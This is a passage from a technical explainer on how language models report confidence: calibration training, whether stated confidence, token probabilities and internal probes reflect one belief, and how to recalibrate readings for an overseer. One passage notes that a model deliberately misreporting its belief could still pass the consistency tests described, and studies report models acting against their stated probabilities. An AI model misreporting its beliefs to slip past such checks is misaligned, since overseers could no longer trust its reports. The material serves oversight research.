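| None of the methods below | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
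| CalibSFT | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Rewarding only correct answers left the model as overconfident as before on maths and more overconfident elsewhere. The calibration reward helped a lot, and starting from CalibSFT helped further. But CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse on the unfamiliar benchmarks, where AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Combining CalibSFT with four other reinforcement learning methods lowered ECE for all of them, but ECE on the unfamiliar benchmarks remained between 0.17 and 0.19. A model that has learned to state its confidence in maths still needs checking before anyone relies on its numbers in another field.

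Confidence training can also fail if the examples are badly chosen. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers to each trivia question from Gemma 3 4B and used the share of correct ones as the target confidence. The registered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. This removed nearly all the low targets. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy dropped by 7.6 points.

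In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli put the discarded questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.501 for a model trained on shuffled targets. But the model now wrote almost nothing except 5% and 95%, and its accuracy was still 7.5 points lower than before training. It was right 77% of the time when it wrote 95% and 22% when it wrote 5%.

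## Do the three readings reflect one underlying belief?

An overseer has to know whether two readings depend on the same credence before converting one into the other. A change of scale can reconcile them if each is an increasing function of that credence, but not if they depend on different quantities.

Let c be the model's credence in a claim, and let two channels give the readings f(c) and g(c), where f and g are strictly increasing. An overseer who sees a reading r from the first channel can work back to the credence and then predict the second reading:

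second reading = g(f⁻¹(r))

If two readings are both increasing functions of one credence, they rank any set of claims in the same order. So if the token probability is higher for claim A than for claim B, but the stated confidence is higher for B, the two can't both be increasing functions of the same credence.

Real readings often don't meet this strict condition. In five small Qwen2.5 models, Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence with a probe's output and with the agreement among sampled answers. Stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with these two readings. The probe and the sampled answers agreed moderately, but the researchers had trained the probe to predict whether the sampled answers would disagree, so some of that agreement came from the training.

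Different ways of asking for confidence also gave different rankings. The models gave a number from 0 to 100, picked one of five labels, and chose between answering and passing. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering scores better than passing on average when the chance of being right is above two thirds. The rank correlations between the three formats were between −0.07 and 0.25. The models stated 90 or higher in 87% of their numerical responses, yet they passed on 27% of those questions.

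Noise can lower the correlation between two readings of a single belief, so a low correlation doesn't prove that there are two beliefs. If two readings each equal the same credence plus an independent random error, and each error has the same variance as the credence, the correlation between the readings is only 0.5. To tell one noisy belief from several beliefs, researchers need many readings of each claim. If all the readings reflect a single credence, they should be unrelated among claims that have the same credence.

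### A latent belief behind sixteen outputs

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applied this idea to nine models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. The models judged 500 cases in each of three domains, estimating whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) was a werewolf, and whether one condition of a social science experiment had a higher average outcome than the other.

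For every case, each model answered 16 different prompts. One answer was a numerical probability, two were choices on five-step scales, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. Twelve of the decisions had explicit stakes, framed in three equivalent ways at each of four probability thresholds (5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%). For the 10% threshold, the first framing was an instruction to act if the probability was at least 10%, the second was a bet that won 9 points or lost 1, and the third made a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability is p, a bet that wins r points or loses 1 has an expected gain of rp − (1 − p). This is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1), which is 10% when r = 9.

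Smolin and Wilder's statistical model gives each case a latent belief z, an unobserved number between 0 and 1, and treats the 16 outputs as independent once z is fixed. Each decision follows the formula

log-odds of acting = α + β × ln(z/(1 − z)), with β > 0

where α and β differ between decisions. Acting and not acting are equally likely when the log-odds of z equal −α/β, and this value of z is the decision threshold. A larger β makes behaviour change more sharply around the threshold. Both decisions in this invented example have a threshold of 10%:

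| Latent belief z | Probability of acting if α = 2.2, β = 1 | Probability of acting if α = 8.8, β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.96 |

The stated probability follows a beta distribution whose mean is z. This puts z on the same scale as the stated probability, so a good fit can't show that the scale is right. If a language model doubled all the log-odds it stated, the log-odds of z would double too, each β would halve, and the predicted decisions would stay the same.

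Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas to some of the cases. On new cases, they estimated z from the three probability answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to outputs with more than two values. For the most capable models, the index was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variance in the outputs. Weaker models were much less predictable.

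Adding a second latent number for each case or letting the curves bend more freely hardly changed the predictions in any of the 27 combinations of model and domain. This is the most direct evidence that one number per case is enough for these outputs.

The results also carried over to new situations. For the decisions with explicit stakes, Smolin and Wilder fitted a single formula:

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the instructed threshold)

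They fitted it on two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then held out domains in the same way. AUROC stayed close to 1 for the best models, but the predictions became much less accurate for weaker ones.

An overseer will rarely collect 16 outputs for each claim, so it matters how well a single stated probability predicts the other outputs. Suppose the stated probability alone predicts them with a concordance of 0.87, and using all the available outputs gives 0.90. Guessing gives 0.50, so the stated probability has 0.37/0.40, or 93%, of the predictive power above guessing. In the actual data, this share was over 90% for the best models and clearly lower for weak ones.

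### Thresholds that shift and beliefs that change

A model can have one belief and still make decisions that don't match it. Smolin and Wilder compared the fitted decision thresholds with the instructed ones in three models. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed ones and barely differed between framings. Those of Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B deviated more and depended on the framing. Models often needed a higher latent belief to accept a bet than to act under an equivalent instruction.

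If a model is told to act at a 10% threshold but consistently acts only when its latent belief reaches 25%, an overseer can learn the shift and correct for it. A weak link between belief and action is harder to deal with, because no correction removes the randomness in the model's actions.

Smaller models also change their stated beliefs when the stakes change. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters on cases from 20 datasets. In one case, a college could offer support to a student who might drop out. The penalty was 100 for unnecessary support and 1,000 for a missed dropout, so the college should offer support if the probability of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. A model that states 30% but doesn't offer support is therefore inconsistent. The models often acted against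 their stated beliefs, and those beliefs changed when the prompt mentioned payoffs, even though the evidence was the same. An overseer may therefore get a different probability by asking during a decision than by asking about the evidence alone.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model to repeat its own earlier probability and take the action that probability implied. This made the models much more coherent, often even in new domains and with new wordings. Coherence between belief and action is therefore partly a skill that a model can learn without learning new facts.

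A model's beliefs also differ between runs. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a case came from differences in the preceding reasoning. An overseer comparing the three readings should take them after the same text, so that differences between runs aren't mistaken for differences between readings.

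### What decisions reveal beyond the stated number

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. They don't assume that the model has any particular preferences. They consider an agent that chooses the probabilities q(a) of its actions to maximise

sum over a of q(a) × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

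where C is a convex penalty that allows for randomness in its choices. The details of a case affect the expected utilities only through the agent's belief. Two testable conditions follow.

The first is sufficiency, which means that among cases with the same stated probability, the model's action should give no further information about the outcome. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients, diagnoses the disease in 40 of them and clears the other 60. If 18 of the diagnosed patients (45%) and 12 of the cleared ones (20%) have the disease, the stated 30% is perfectly calibrated, but the model's decisions contain information about the patients that the stated probability doesn't.

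The second condition is monotonicity. As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better if the disease is present. The models in this study could diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer, so Yamin and colleagues checked whether any set of preferences over these three actions would make the choices shift consistently in that direction.

One study tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. Each model gave its probability and its decision in separate conversations. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test.

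The size of the failure varied by model. When the researchers predicted the diagnosis from the stated probability, adding the model's action reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 5% to 6% for the others. The reduction was clearly above zero in 8 of the 16 combinations. Only one combination, Llama 4 Scout on childhood fever, violated monotonicity. Nine showed a strict increase, and the other six were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way.

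Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not restore sufficiency, since any map would still give all 100 patients in the example the same number.

A model that fails the sufficiency test may still have a single belief. It might have a credence of 0.45 for some patients and 0.20 for others but write "30%" for all of them. It would then be acting on one belief but stating it imprecisely. Smolin and Wilder's results fit this explanation. After accounting for z, which they inferred from all 16 outputs, they found that the same leftover information was below 5% in relative terms for highly capable models. The two studies used different tasks, models and measures, so imprecise reporting may not explain the whole difference between their results.

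Passing both tests would show only that some rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved the same way. A model that deliberately misreported its belief might also pass both. A model that acted and reported at random would pass the sufficiency test, because its actions would carry no information about the patients.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Evidence from inside the network seems to give less support to the idea of a single belief. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each prompt, they asked the model either to solve a problem or to rate, from 0 to 100, how confident it was that it could solve the problem, but never both.

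The researchers fitted one linear probe to predict how often the model succeeded in 50 attempts, and another to predict its stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained up to 55% of the variance on new questions, and the second up to 85%. The cosine between their weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular).

Two probes can give matching readings even when their weights are perpendicular. Suppose two activations, h₁ and h₂, always rise and fall together. If one probe reads only h₁ and the other reads only h₂, the cosine between their weights is 0, but their outputs always agree. We therefore can't tell from the angle between the weights whether the two readings reflect the same belief.

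Miao and Ungar ran further checks that used up to ten directions for each quantity. In one, they removed all the accuracy directions and found that a probe could still predict stated confidence almost as well. But removing h₁ would also leave h₂ intact, so this check has the same weakness. Two other checks avoid it and show that accuracy and stated confidence overlap very little in these models. Even the most favourable combinations of the two sets of directions had a correlation of at most 0.40, and each set explained less than 6% of the variance in the other quantity.

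The relationship also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar used a different method, which subtracts average activations for low values from those for high values. They found a cosine of up to +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They suggest that reasoning about the problem interferes with the rating. However, their combined prompt asks for the rating first, so the written solution can't be what interferes with it.

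These results show that stated confidence reflects little of the information that predicts success. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* supports the same conclusion. On factual recall and logical reasoning, its probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence did.

But a probe that predicts success may pick up signs of difficulty that the model never uses when it judges itself. Miao and Ungar had to steer each rating towards the probe's estimate before the stated confidence reflected the information the probe had found in the network. This lowered ECE on maths problems from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B.

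### Two readings that each predict abstention

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared token probability with stated confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. The token reading was the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling. For the stated reading, the model received its answer in a separate prompt and chose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

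The correlation between stated confidence and token probability was between 0.32 and 0.43, so each explained 10% to 18% of the variance in the other. Stated confidence was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for token probability.

The four models then received the same questions with an option to abstain. For every model, adding either reading to the other improved predictions of when it would abstain. For GPT-4o, pseudo-R², a measure of explained variation, was 0.153 with token probability alone, 0.148 with stated confidence alone and 0.215 with both. Stated confidence still added information after recalibration, so a difference in scale can't explain the result.

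One noisy belief could produce the same pattern. Two inaccurate thermometers in a room would each improve a prediction of when the heating switches on, although the room has only one temperature. The evidence from activations is more informative. Kumaran and colleagues fitted linear probes to Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before the answer. The probes explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% in the token reading. The activations added 27 percentage points to what the token reading explained about stated confidence, and 45 points to what stated confidence explained about the token reading. The researchers conclude that both readings are partial views of a richer internal representation.

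A rough calculation from their figures also suggests that the two readings have a large component in common and that each has a component of its own. If a single number in the activations accounted for everything the probes could predict about both readings, the correlation between the readings would be about √(0.39 × 0.58) = 0.48. If the predictable parts were unrelated, it would be close to 0. The correlation measured in Gemma was 0.37, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.37/0.48 = 0.77 between the predictable parts. This assumes that the unpredictable parts are unrelated, which fits the finding that neither reading added much once the activations were known. Better probes would explain more of each reading and so lower the estimate.

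The model may not form both readings at the position whose activations predict them. In the earlier patching experiments on how models compute stated confidence, Kumaran and colleagues found that activations at this position had no causal effect on the stated number, which depended on a later token.

The abstention study also changed the model's confidence directly, by steering Gemma's activations along a direction linked to confidence. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. The direction therefore affects behaviour, but the test doesn't isolate confidence from the tendency to abstain. The researchers built the direction from the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so it reflects both.

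In a final test, the models were prompted to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold. A model with a token reading of 80% that followed this rule exactly would be equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 80%. At the same reading, DeepSeek reached this even split at a threshold of about 76%, Qwen at 67% and GPT-4o at 46%. Smolin and Wilder found similar shifts in weaker models.

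### Do the behavioural and internal findings conflict?

The studies measure beliefs about different things, using different readings and mostly different models.

| Study | What the belief is about | Readings compared | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smolin and Wilder | An event, such as a patient having a disease | Stated probabilities and decisions | Nine, from 4 billion parameters to recent commercial models |
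| Yamin and colleagues, clinical tests | A patient's diagnosis | Stated probability and decisions | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout |
| Miao and Ungar | The model's own chance of solving a problem | Stated confidence and an accuracy probe | Three families with 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention study | Whether the model's chosen answer is right | Token probability, stated confidence and abstention | GPT-4o and three open models |

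The findings don't contradict each other directly. Smolin and Wilder's single latent belief connects stated confidence with decisions, but they didn't test whether it also explains token probabilities or probe readings. A model may also have a stable credence that a patient has kidney disease and still be bad at judging whether it can solve a maths problem.

Capability explains part of the difference. Miao and Ungar studied models in the size range where Smolin and Wilder found weaker coherence, and they acknowledge that their result may not hold for larger models. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation between token probability and stated confidence was only 0.41 even in DeepSeek 671B.

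Written reasoning may also contribute to the agreement. Smolin and Wilder prompted the model to reason before answering, whereas the abstention study asked for only an option number and a confidence label. A model that reasons first can write down an estimate and base its answer on it, which could reduce noise. But reasoning can't be the only source of agreement, because Smolin and Wilder collected their 16 outputs with separate prompts, and the model had to reach similar estimates each time.

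A more decisive experiment, which none of these studies includes, would take all three readings repeatedly from one strong model, using the same claims and the same preceding text. It would then test whether a single latent belief explains the readings.

An overseer with labelled claims can run a simpler check before converting one reading into another. The overseer recalibrates one reading, then tests whether adding the other improves predictions of which claims are true. If it does, the second reading contains information that the first lacks, and a conversion can match the two only on average. With a correlation of 0.4, the best linear conversion leaves 84% of the variance in the second reading unexplained. Claims with a stated confidence of 90% might then have an average token probability of 0.8, while the token probabilities of individual claims lie far above or below that average.

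## How can the three readings be put on one scale?

To compare a token probability of 0.80 with a stated confidence of 0.95, an overseer has to measure how often claims with each reading are true. If 72% of claims with the first reading and 71% of claims with the second are true, the two readings are about equally strong evidence that a claim is true. A recalibration map estimates this frequency for every possible reading. Each channel needs its own map because each has its own distortions.

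### From known outcomes to a map

The overseer first collects claims whose truth is known and takes all three readings of each. These claims should be similar in subject and difficulty to the ones the overseer will judge later, and the model, prompts, scoring context and probe should stay the same. The label must record whether the claim is true if the reading measures credence in a claim, or whether the answer is right if it measures confidence in an answer.

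Next, the overseer turns each reading p into its log-odds, x. A stated 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so the overseer must replace it with a nearby value. Counting 100% as 99.5% gives log-odds of 5.3. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) instead adds one billionth to each stated probability before taking logarithms, which puts 100% at 20.7. This choice also affects the map for every other reading, because a single wrong answer at 20.7 can sharply lower the fitted slope.

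The overseer then fits a map for each channel on some of the claims, usually by minimising the log score, and tests it on the rest. The test should compare the mapped readings with the raw ones, because a map can make them worse. Different versions of one question should be kept together, either all in the fitting set or all in the test set, or the results will look too good. After fitting, the overseer can apply the base-rate correction described for probes if the base rate will be different in deployment.

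### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

With two options, temperature scaling multiplies the log-odds by one positive number, β:

calibrated log-odds = βx

Multiplying the log-odds of p by β replaces p with p^β / (p^β + (1 − p)^β). With more than two options, the overseer raises each option's probability to the power β and renormalises. Mattei and Loureiro show that this gives the same result as scaling the model's logits, so the overseer needs only the probabilities. They trace the method to the statistician David Cox, who used β in 1958 to test probability forecasts. A fitted β above 1 means the forecasts vary too little, and a β below 1 means they vary too much.

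Temperature scaling always leaves a probability of 0.5 unchanged, so it assumes that the channel is not biased towards "yes" or "no". The small model that answered YES to every logic question violates this assumption, and no temperature could have corrected its answers.

The method also fails when the model makes no errors on the labelled data. The log score then keeps improving as β grows, and the best fit turns every reading into certainty. This can easily happen with a small sample. A model that is right 95% of the time has a 13% chance of answering 40 questions without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro suggest limiting β to at most 1, so that the map can't make the readings more confident, or adding a mild penalty to the fit.

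Platt scaling adds an intercept:

calibrated log-odds = ax + b

The slope a stretches or compresses the readings, and b shifts them all up or down. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, note that this form follows if the scores of true claims and the scores of false claims are both normally distributed with the same variance. If the two groups have means μ₁ and μ₀ and variance σ², the log of the ratio between their densities at x is

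((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ²) × x − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2σ²)

If the readings x for true and false claims follow normal distributions with the same variance, the log of the likelihood ratio is a straight line in x. By Bayes' rule, adding the log-odds of the base rate gives the log-odds that the claim is true. For example, if readings are in log-odds and the average reading is 2 for true claims and 1 for false ones, with a variance of 2 for both, the slope is 0.5. The more the two groups overlap, the lower the slope and the weaker the evidence from a high reading.

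Two hundred labelled claims give only a rough estimate of the slope. Suppose half of them have a reading of 0.60 and half 0.95, and the readings are perfectly calibrated, so the true slope is 1. The standard error of the fitted slope is about 0.2, so estimates between 0.6 and 1.4 would be unsurprising. If every claim had a reading of 0.95, the data couldn't separate the slope from the intercept.

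"Platt scaling" can also mean fitting the same curve to the raw probability p instead of its log-odds. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that this version miscalibrates readings that are already calibrated, because a logistic curve in p cannot equal p everywhere. It also fits overconfident readings poorly. When the curve is fitted to log-odds, a = 1 and b = 0 leave every reading unchanged, and a slope a below 1 corrects overconfidence.

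### Beta calibration and isotonic regression

Stated confidence in the news forecasts discussed earlier was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. A single slope can't fit both halves. Beta calibration, which Silva Filho and colleagues also describe, has a separate coefficient for each end of the scale:

calibrated log-odds = a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c

The parameter b has the most effect on readings near 1, where ln p hardly changes, and a has the most effect on readings near 0. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.35, a reading of 0.90 falls to 0.80 and 0.99 falls to 0.93, while 0.10 rises only to 0.13 and 0.01 to 0.014. If a and b are equal, the formula becomes Platt scaling on log-odds. The formula follows from assuming that the readings of true claims and of false claims each have a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1.

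Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher reading never means a lower frequency of truth. It sorts the claims by their readings and finds the best-fitting function that never decreases. Suppose six claims, from lowest reading to highest, are false, true, false, true, true and true. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method pools them, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 and 1. Fitted to only six claims, the function would give some new claims a probability of 0 or 1, and one mistake among those would make the log score infinite.

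Each flat step is an average over the claims in it, so a step with 30 claims and a true frequency of 0.80 has a standard error of 0.07. The method suits stated confidence when there is plenty of data, because models use so few different numbers. It then mostly replaces each number with how often the model was right when it wrote that number.

| Map | Numbers to fit | Main assumption | Data needed |
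|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Errors are symmetrical around 0.5 | Least, but must include wrong answers |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 2 | The correction is a straight line in log-odds | A few hundred claims with varied readings |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Readings of true and of false claims have beta distributions | More, including readings near both 0 and 1 |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | Higher readings never mean lower frequencies | Dozens of claims for every step |

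A related method shows how uncertain each step is. Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, used Venn–Abers prediction, which fits isotonic regression twice for every new claim, once as if the claim were false and once as if it were true. Suppose the new claim lands in a step with nine labelled claims, of which seven are true. The two fits give 7/10 and 8/10, and the recommended formula combines them into a single probability:

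p = 0.80 / (1 − 0.70 + 0.80) = 0.73

With 99 labelled claims in the step, 77 of them true, the two fits would give 0.77 and 0.78. The overseer can use the gap to judge how much the answer depends on scarce data. The method's guarantee requires new claims to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

Giovannotti and Gammerman applied Venn–Abers calibration to the "Yes" and "No" scores of Llama 2 7B on 12,697 reading-comprehension questions, using about 2,500 for calibration and the rest for testing. One version of the raw token probabilities was best calibrated at a temperature of about 1.8 and much worse at higher or lower temperatures. The Venn–Abers readings were consistently better calibrated. With two tokens, they also don't depend on the temperature, because changing it doesn't change the order of the claims.

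### The same straight line in human judgement

Psychologists use the formula for Platt scaling to describe how people distort probabilities. Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*, give the linear-in-log-odds model as

log-odds of perceived probability = γ × (log-odds of true probability) + β

where γ is the slope and β is now the intercept. People typically have a slope below 1, so they overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, most of the 22 people who estimated relative frequencies showed this pattern, though a few showed the opposite. The slope and intercept aren't fixed traits, since experimenters can change both, according to *The bounded log-odds model of frequency and probability distortion* (2019).

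*Dissecting Bayes* writes the intercept as (1 − γ) times the log-odds of a crossover probability, the one value that people perceive correctly. The crossover is also useful for reading a recalibration map. A map with slope 0.5 and intercept −0.6 has its crossover at log-odds of −1.2, a probability of 0.23, so it lowers every reading above 0.23 and raises every reading below it.

The psychological model predicts a forecaster's reported probability from the true probability. A recalibration map does the reverse, so without noise each is the inverse of the other. If a forecaster multiplies the true log-odds by 0.6, the map needs a slope of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 to recover them.

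Noise changes this. Suppose true log-odds vary around 0 with a variance of 4, and each report is 0.6 times the true value plus random noise with a variance of 1. The best straight-line estimate of the true log-odds from the report then has a slope of

(0.6 × 4) / (0.6² × 4 + 1) = 0.98

This forecaster hedges heavily, but its reports need almost no correction, because a high report is often high by chance. If the overseer averages ten reports with independent noise, the noise variance falls to 0.1 and the slope rises to 1.56. Single readings and averages of several readings therefore need different maps.

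Tong and colleagues argue that human distortion comes from noise of this kind. In their theory, the brain stores a noisy version of the probability and reports its best guess, the average of the values that could have produced that signal. If the stored signal is in log-odds with a small noise variance σ², and all true probabilities are equally common, the average error is about

2σ² p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

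With σ² = 0.1, people would report a true probability of 0.10 as 0.114 on average, and 0.90 as 0.886. But these best guesses are already calibrated if the person is right about how common each probability is. Events reported as 0.886 then happen 88.6% of the time. The slope of a recalibration map therefore has to be estimated from outcomes grouped by the model's reported probability, not from how much it hedges on near-certain events.

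### Softmax on stated probabilities

Software for temperature scaling usually expects logits. If an overseer gives it stated probabilities instead, it treats them as logits and applies softmax to numbers that are already probabilities. Suppose a model states 0.99 for "positive" and 0.01 for "negative". The software returns

exp(0.99) / (exp(0.99) + exp(0.01)) = 0.73

Wang and colleagues identified this error and proved that, with K options, the result can't exceed e/(K − 1 + e), even if the stated confidence is 100%. This limit is 0.73 for two options, 0.40 for five and 0.04 for sixty.

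Taking logarithms first solves this. Softmax of ln 0.99 and ln 0.01 gives back 0.99 and 0.01, and dividing the logarithms by a temperature then works as intended. For example, a temperature of 2 (a β of 0.5) turns 0.99 into 0.91. Softmax of the logarithms also rescales stated probabilities that don't sum to 1 so that they do. Such probabilities were a common problem in 2024. On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, the open model Mixtral gave probabilities that summed to 1 only 58% to 75% of the time.

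Wang and colleagues also found that fitting a temperature can hide the mistake. For Claude 2 on film reviews, the best temperature was 1.12 with logarithms and 0.30 without. The model was slightly overconfident, but someone who saw only the 0.30 would conclude that it was underconfident. The mistake wasn't apparent from the calibrated results either, because they were better without logarithms. ECE was 1.6% without them and 3.1% with them, and the average log score over three datasets was better without them for all three models.

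There is a likely explanation for this odd result. With two options, softmax of p/τ and (1 − p)/τ equals

sigmoid((2p − 1)/τ)

which is the raw-probability version of Platt scaling with its midpoint fixed at 0.5. At a temperature of 0.30, it can't go above 0.966, so a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence adds 3.4 to the log score. The version with logarithms puts a stated 100% at log-odds of 20.7, or 18.5 after dividing by 1.12, and the same wrong answer adds 18.5. The mistaken method acted as a cap on extreme statements. An overseer can get the same protection by replacing stated values of 0% and 100% with less extreme ones before taking logarithms.

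### Does recalibration help on real forecasts?

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compared several maps on the stated forecasts of OpenAI's o3. Its system runs ten copies of the model, which search the news and forecast an event separately. The paper found that the model hedged. When asked whether a swimmer's 14-year-old world record would survive another month, it estimated 98%, then lowered this to 97% for unknown risks. Platt scaling with a slope of √3 (about 1.73) and no intercept would raise 97% to 99.8%, and 60% to 67%.

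They took the √3 from earlier work on combining forecasts, so it didn't depend on their own data. They also fitted some maps to all the benchmark's other questions and others to an older set of forecasting questions. The table gives Brier scores for the average of the ten forecasts, which scored 0.1140 without correction.

| Correction | Fixed slope of √3 | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on other data |
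|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression | | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

When fitted on other data, isotonic regression kept only about a seventh of the improvement it made when fitted on the same benchmark, while Platt scaling kept about half. A flexible map learns details of its training questions that don't carry over to new ones. A fixed slope of √3 did almost as well as the fitted slope, though this was partly luck, since nothing guaranteed that √3 would suit this model.

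The map helped most for forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8. Changing a forecast that is already near certainty barely affects its Brier score. Raising a correct forecast from 0.995 to 0.999 improves the score by 0.000024, so these results give little evidence about whether a slope of √3 is right for extreme forecasts. Stretching also makes every forecast on the wrong side of 0.5 worse.

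A newer model gave a different result. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system on Gemini 3.1 Pro and tested it on 400 questions from ForecastBench, the benchmark that Alur and colleagues had used. Platt scaling brought no clear overall improvement. Murphy also tried a version with a separate offset for each source of questions:

calibrated log-odds = ax + b + (offset for the source)

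A penalty keeps the offsets small. This version allows for errors that differ between sources, such as overconfidence on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfidence on questions about economic statistics. It didn't clearly help either.

Murphy kept other dates of the same question in the data used for fitting, which tends to make a map look better than it is. That makes the lack of a clear gain more convincing, but the test could have missed a small gain. Murphy's main measure is the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The improvement in Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 is about one point on this index, and the 95% interval in another paired comparison on the same questions was more than two points wide.

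Preliminary tests on a different model, Kimi K2.5, did show gains of about this size. Platt scaling added 0.7 points when the prompt included a human crowd's forecasts and 1.5 points when it didn't. Murphy suggests the crowd's forecast already corrects much of the model's error.

How each system averages its forecasts may also matter. Murphy's calibrated system averaged the log-odds of five runs, whereas Alur and colleagues averaged probabilities. For forecasts of 0.60, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, averaging probabilities gives 0.83, but averaging log-odds gives 0.90, which leaves less hedging to correct. A slope that works for one model and procedure may therefore be wrong for another. An overseer should keep the raw readings if no map improves on them on held-out claims.

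### Three readings of one claim

Suppose an overseer fits Platt scaling to each channel on labelled claims, then takes three readings of a new claim. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Channel | Raw reading | Log-odds | Slope | Intercept | Converted log-odds | Converted reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 1.39 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
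| Linear probe | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The gap between the highest and lowest raw readings is 2.1 in log-odds. After conversion the gap is 0.2, and all three channels indicate that claims like this one are true about 70% of the time. Stated confidence was the highest reading before conversion, but the token probability is slightly higher afterward.

The channels differ in slope. The model's stated confidence is exaggerated, so the map halves its log-odds and then lowers it further. The token probability is too high here, but its slope is above 1, so the map raises token probabilities above the crossover at 0.97.

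The agreement depends on how accurate the fitted numbers are. If the slope for stated confidence were 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the same intercept, the converted reading would be 0.81. An error of that size is plausible with 200 labelled claims, although in a real fit the intercept would usually shift to offset part of it. An overseer can check the accuracy by refitting the maps on random resamples of the labelled claims and measuring how much the three converted readings change.

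### Converting to outcomes or to another channel

The converted reading of 0.71 estimates how often the model is right when it states 95%. It doesn't mean that the model's credence is 0.71. The model may really be 95% sure but overconfident, and a map fitted to outcomes removes this overconfidence along with any distortion in how the model reports its credence. The data can't separate the two, because both make the stated confidence higher than the model's accuracy.

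If a model firmly believes a set of popular myths and states 95% confidence in each, a map fitted to those myths would convert that 95% to nearly 0. The converted number is right for deciding whether to rely on the model's answers, but it would mislead someone predicting what the model will do, because the model will act as if the myths were true.

An overseer who wants to preserve the model's credence, even if it is mistaken, can instead map the channels to each other. This requires two readings of the same claims, but can be done without knowing whether the claims are true. Predicting one channel's log-odds from the other's with linear regression shrinks the result towards the average. Suppose both channels have average log-odds of 1.5, the same spread and a correlation of 0.4. Regression converts a stated 0.95 into a token probability of 0.89, and converts that 0.89 back into a stated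 0.85.

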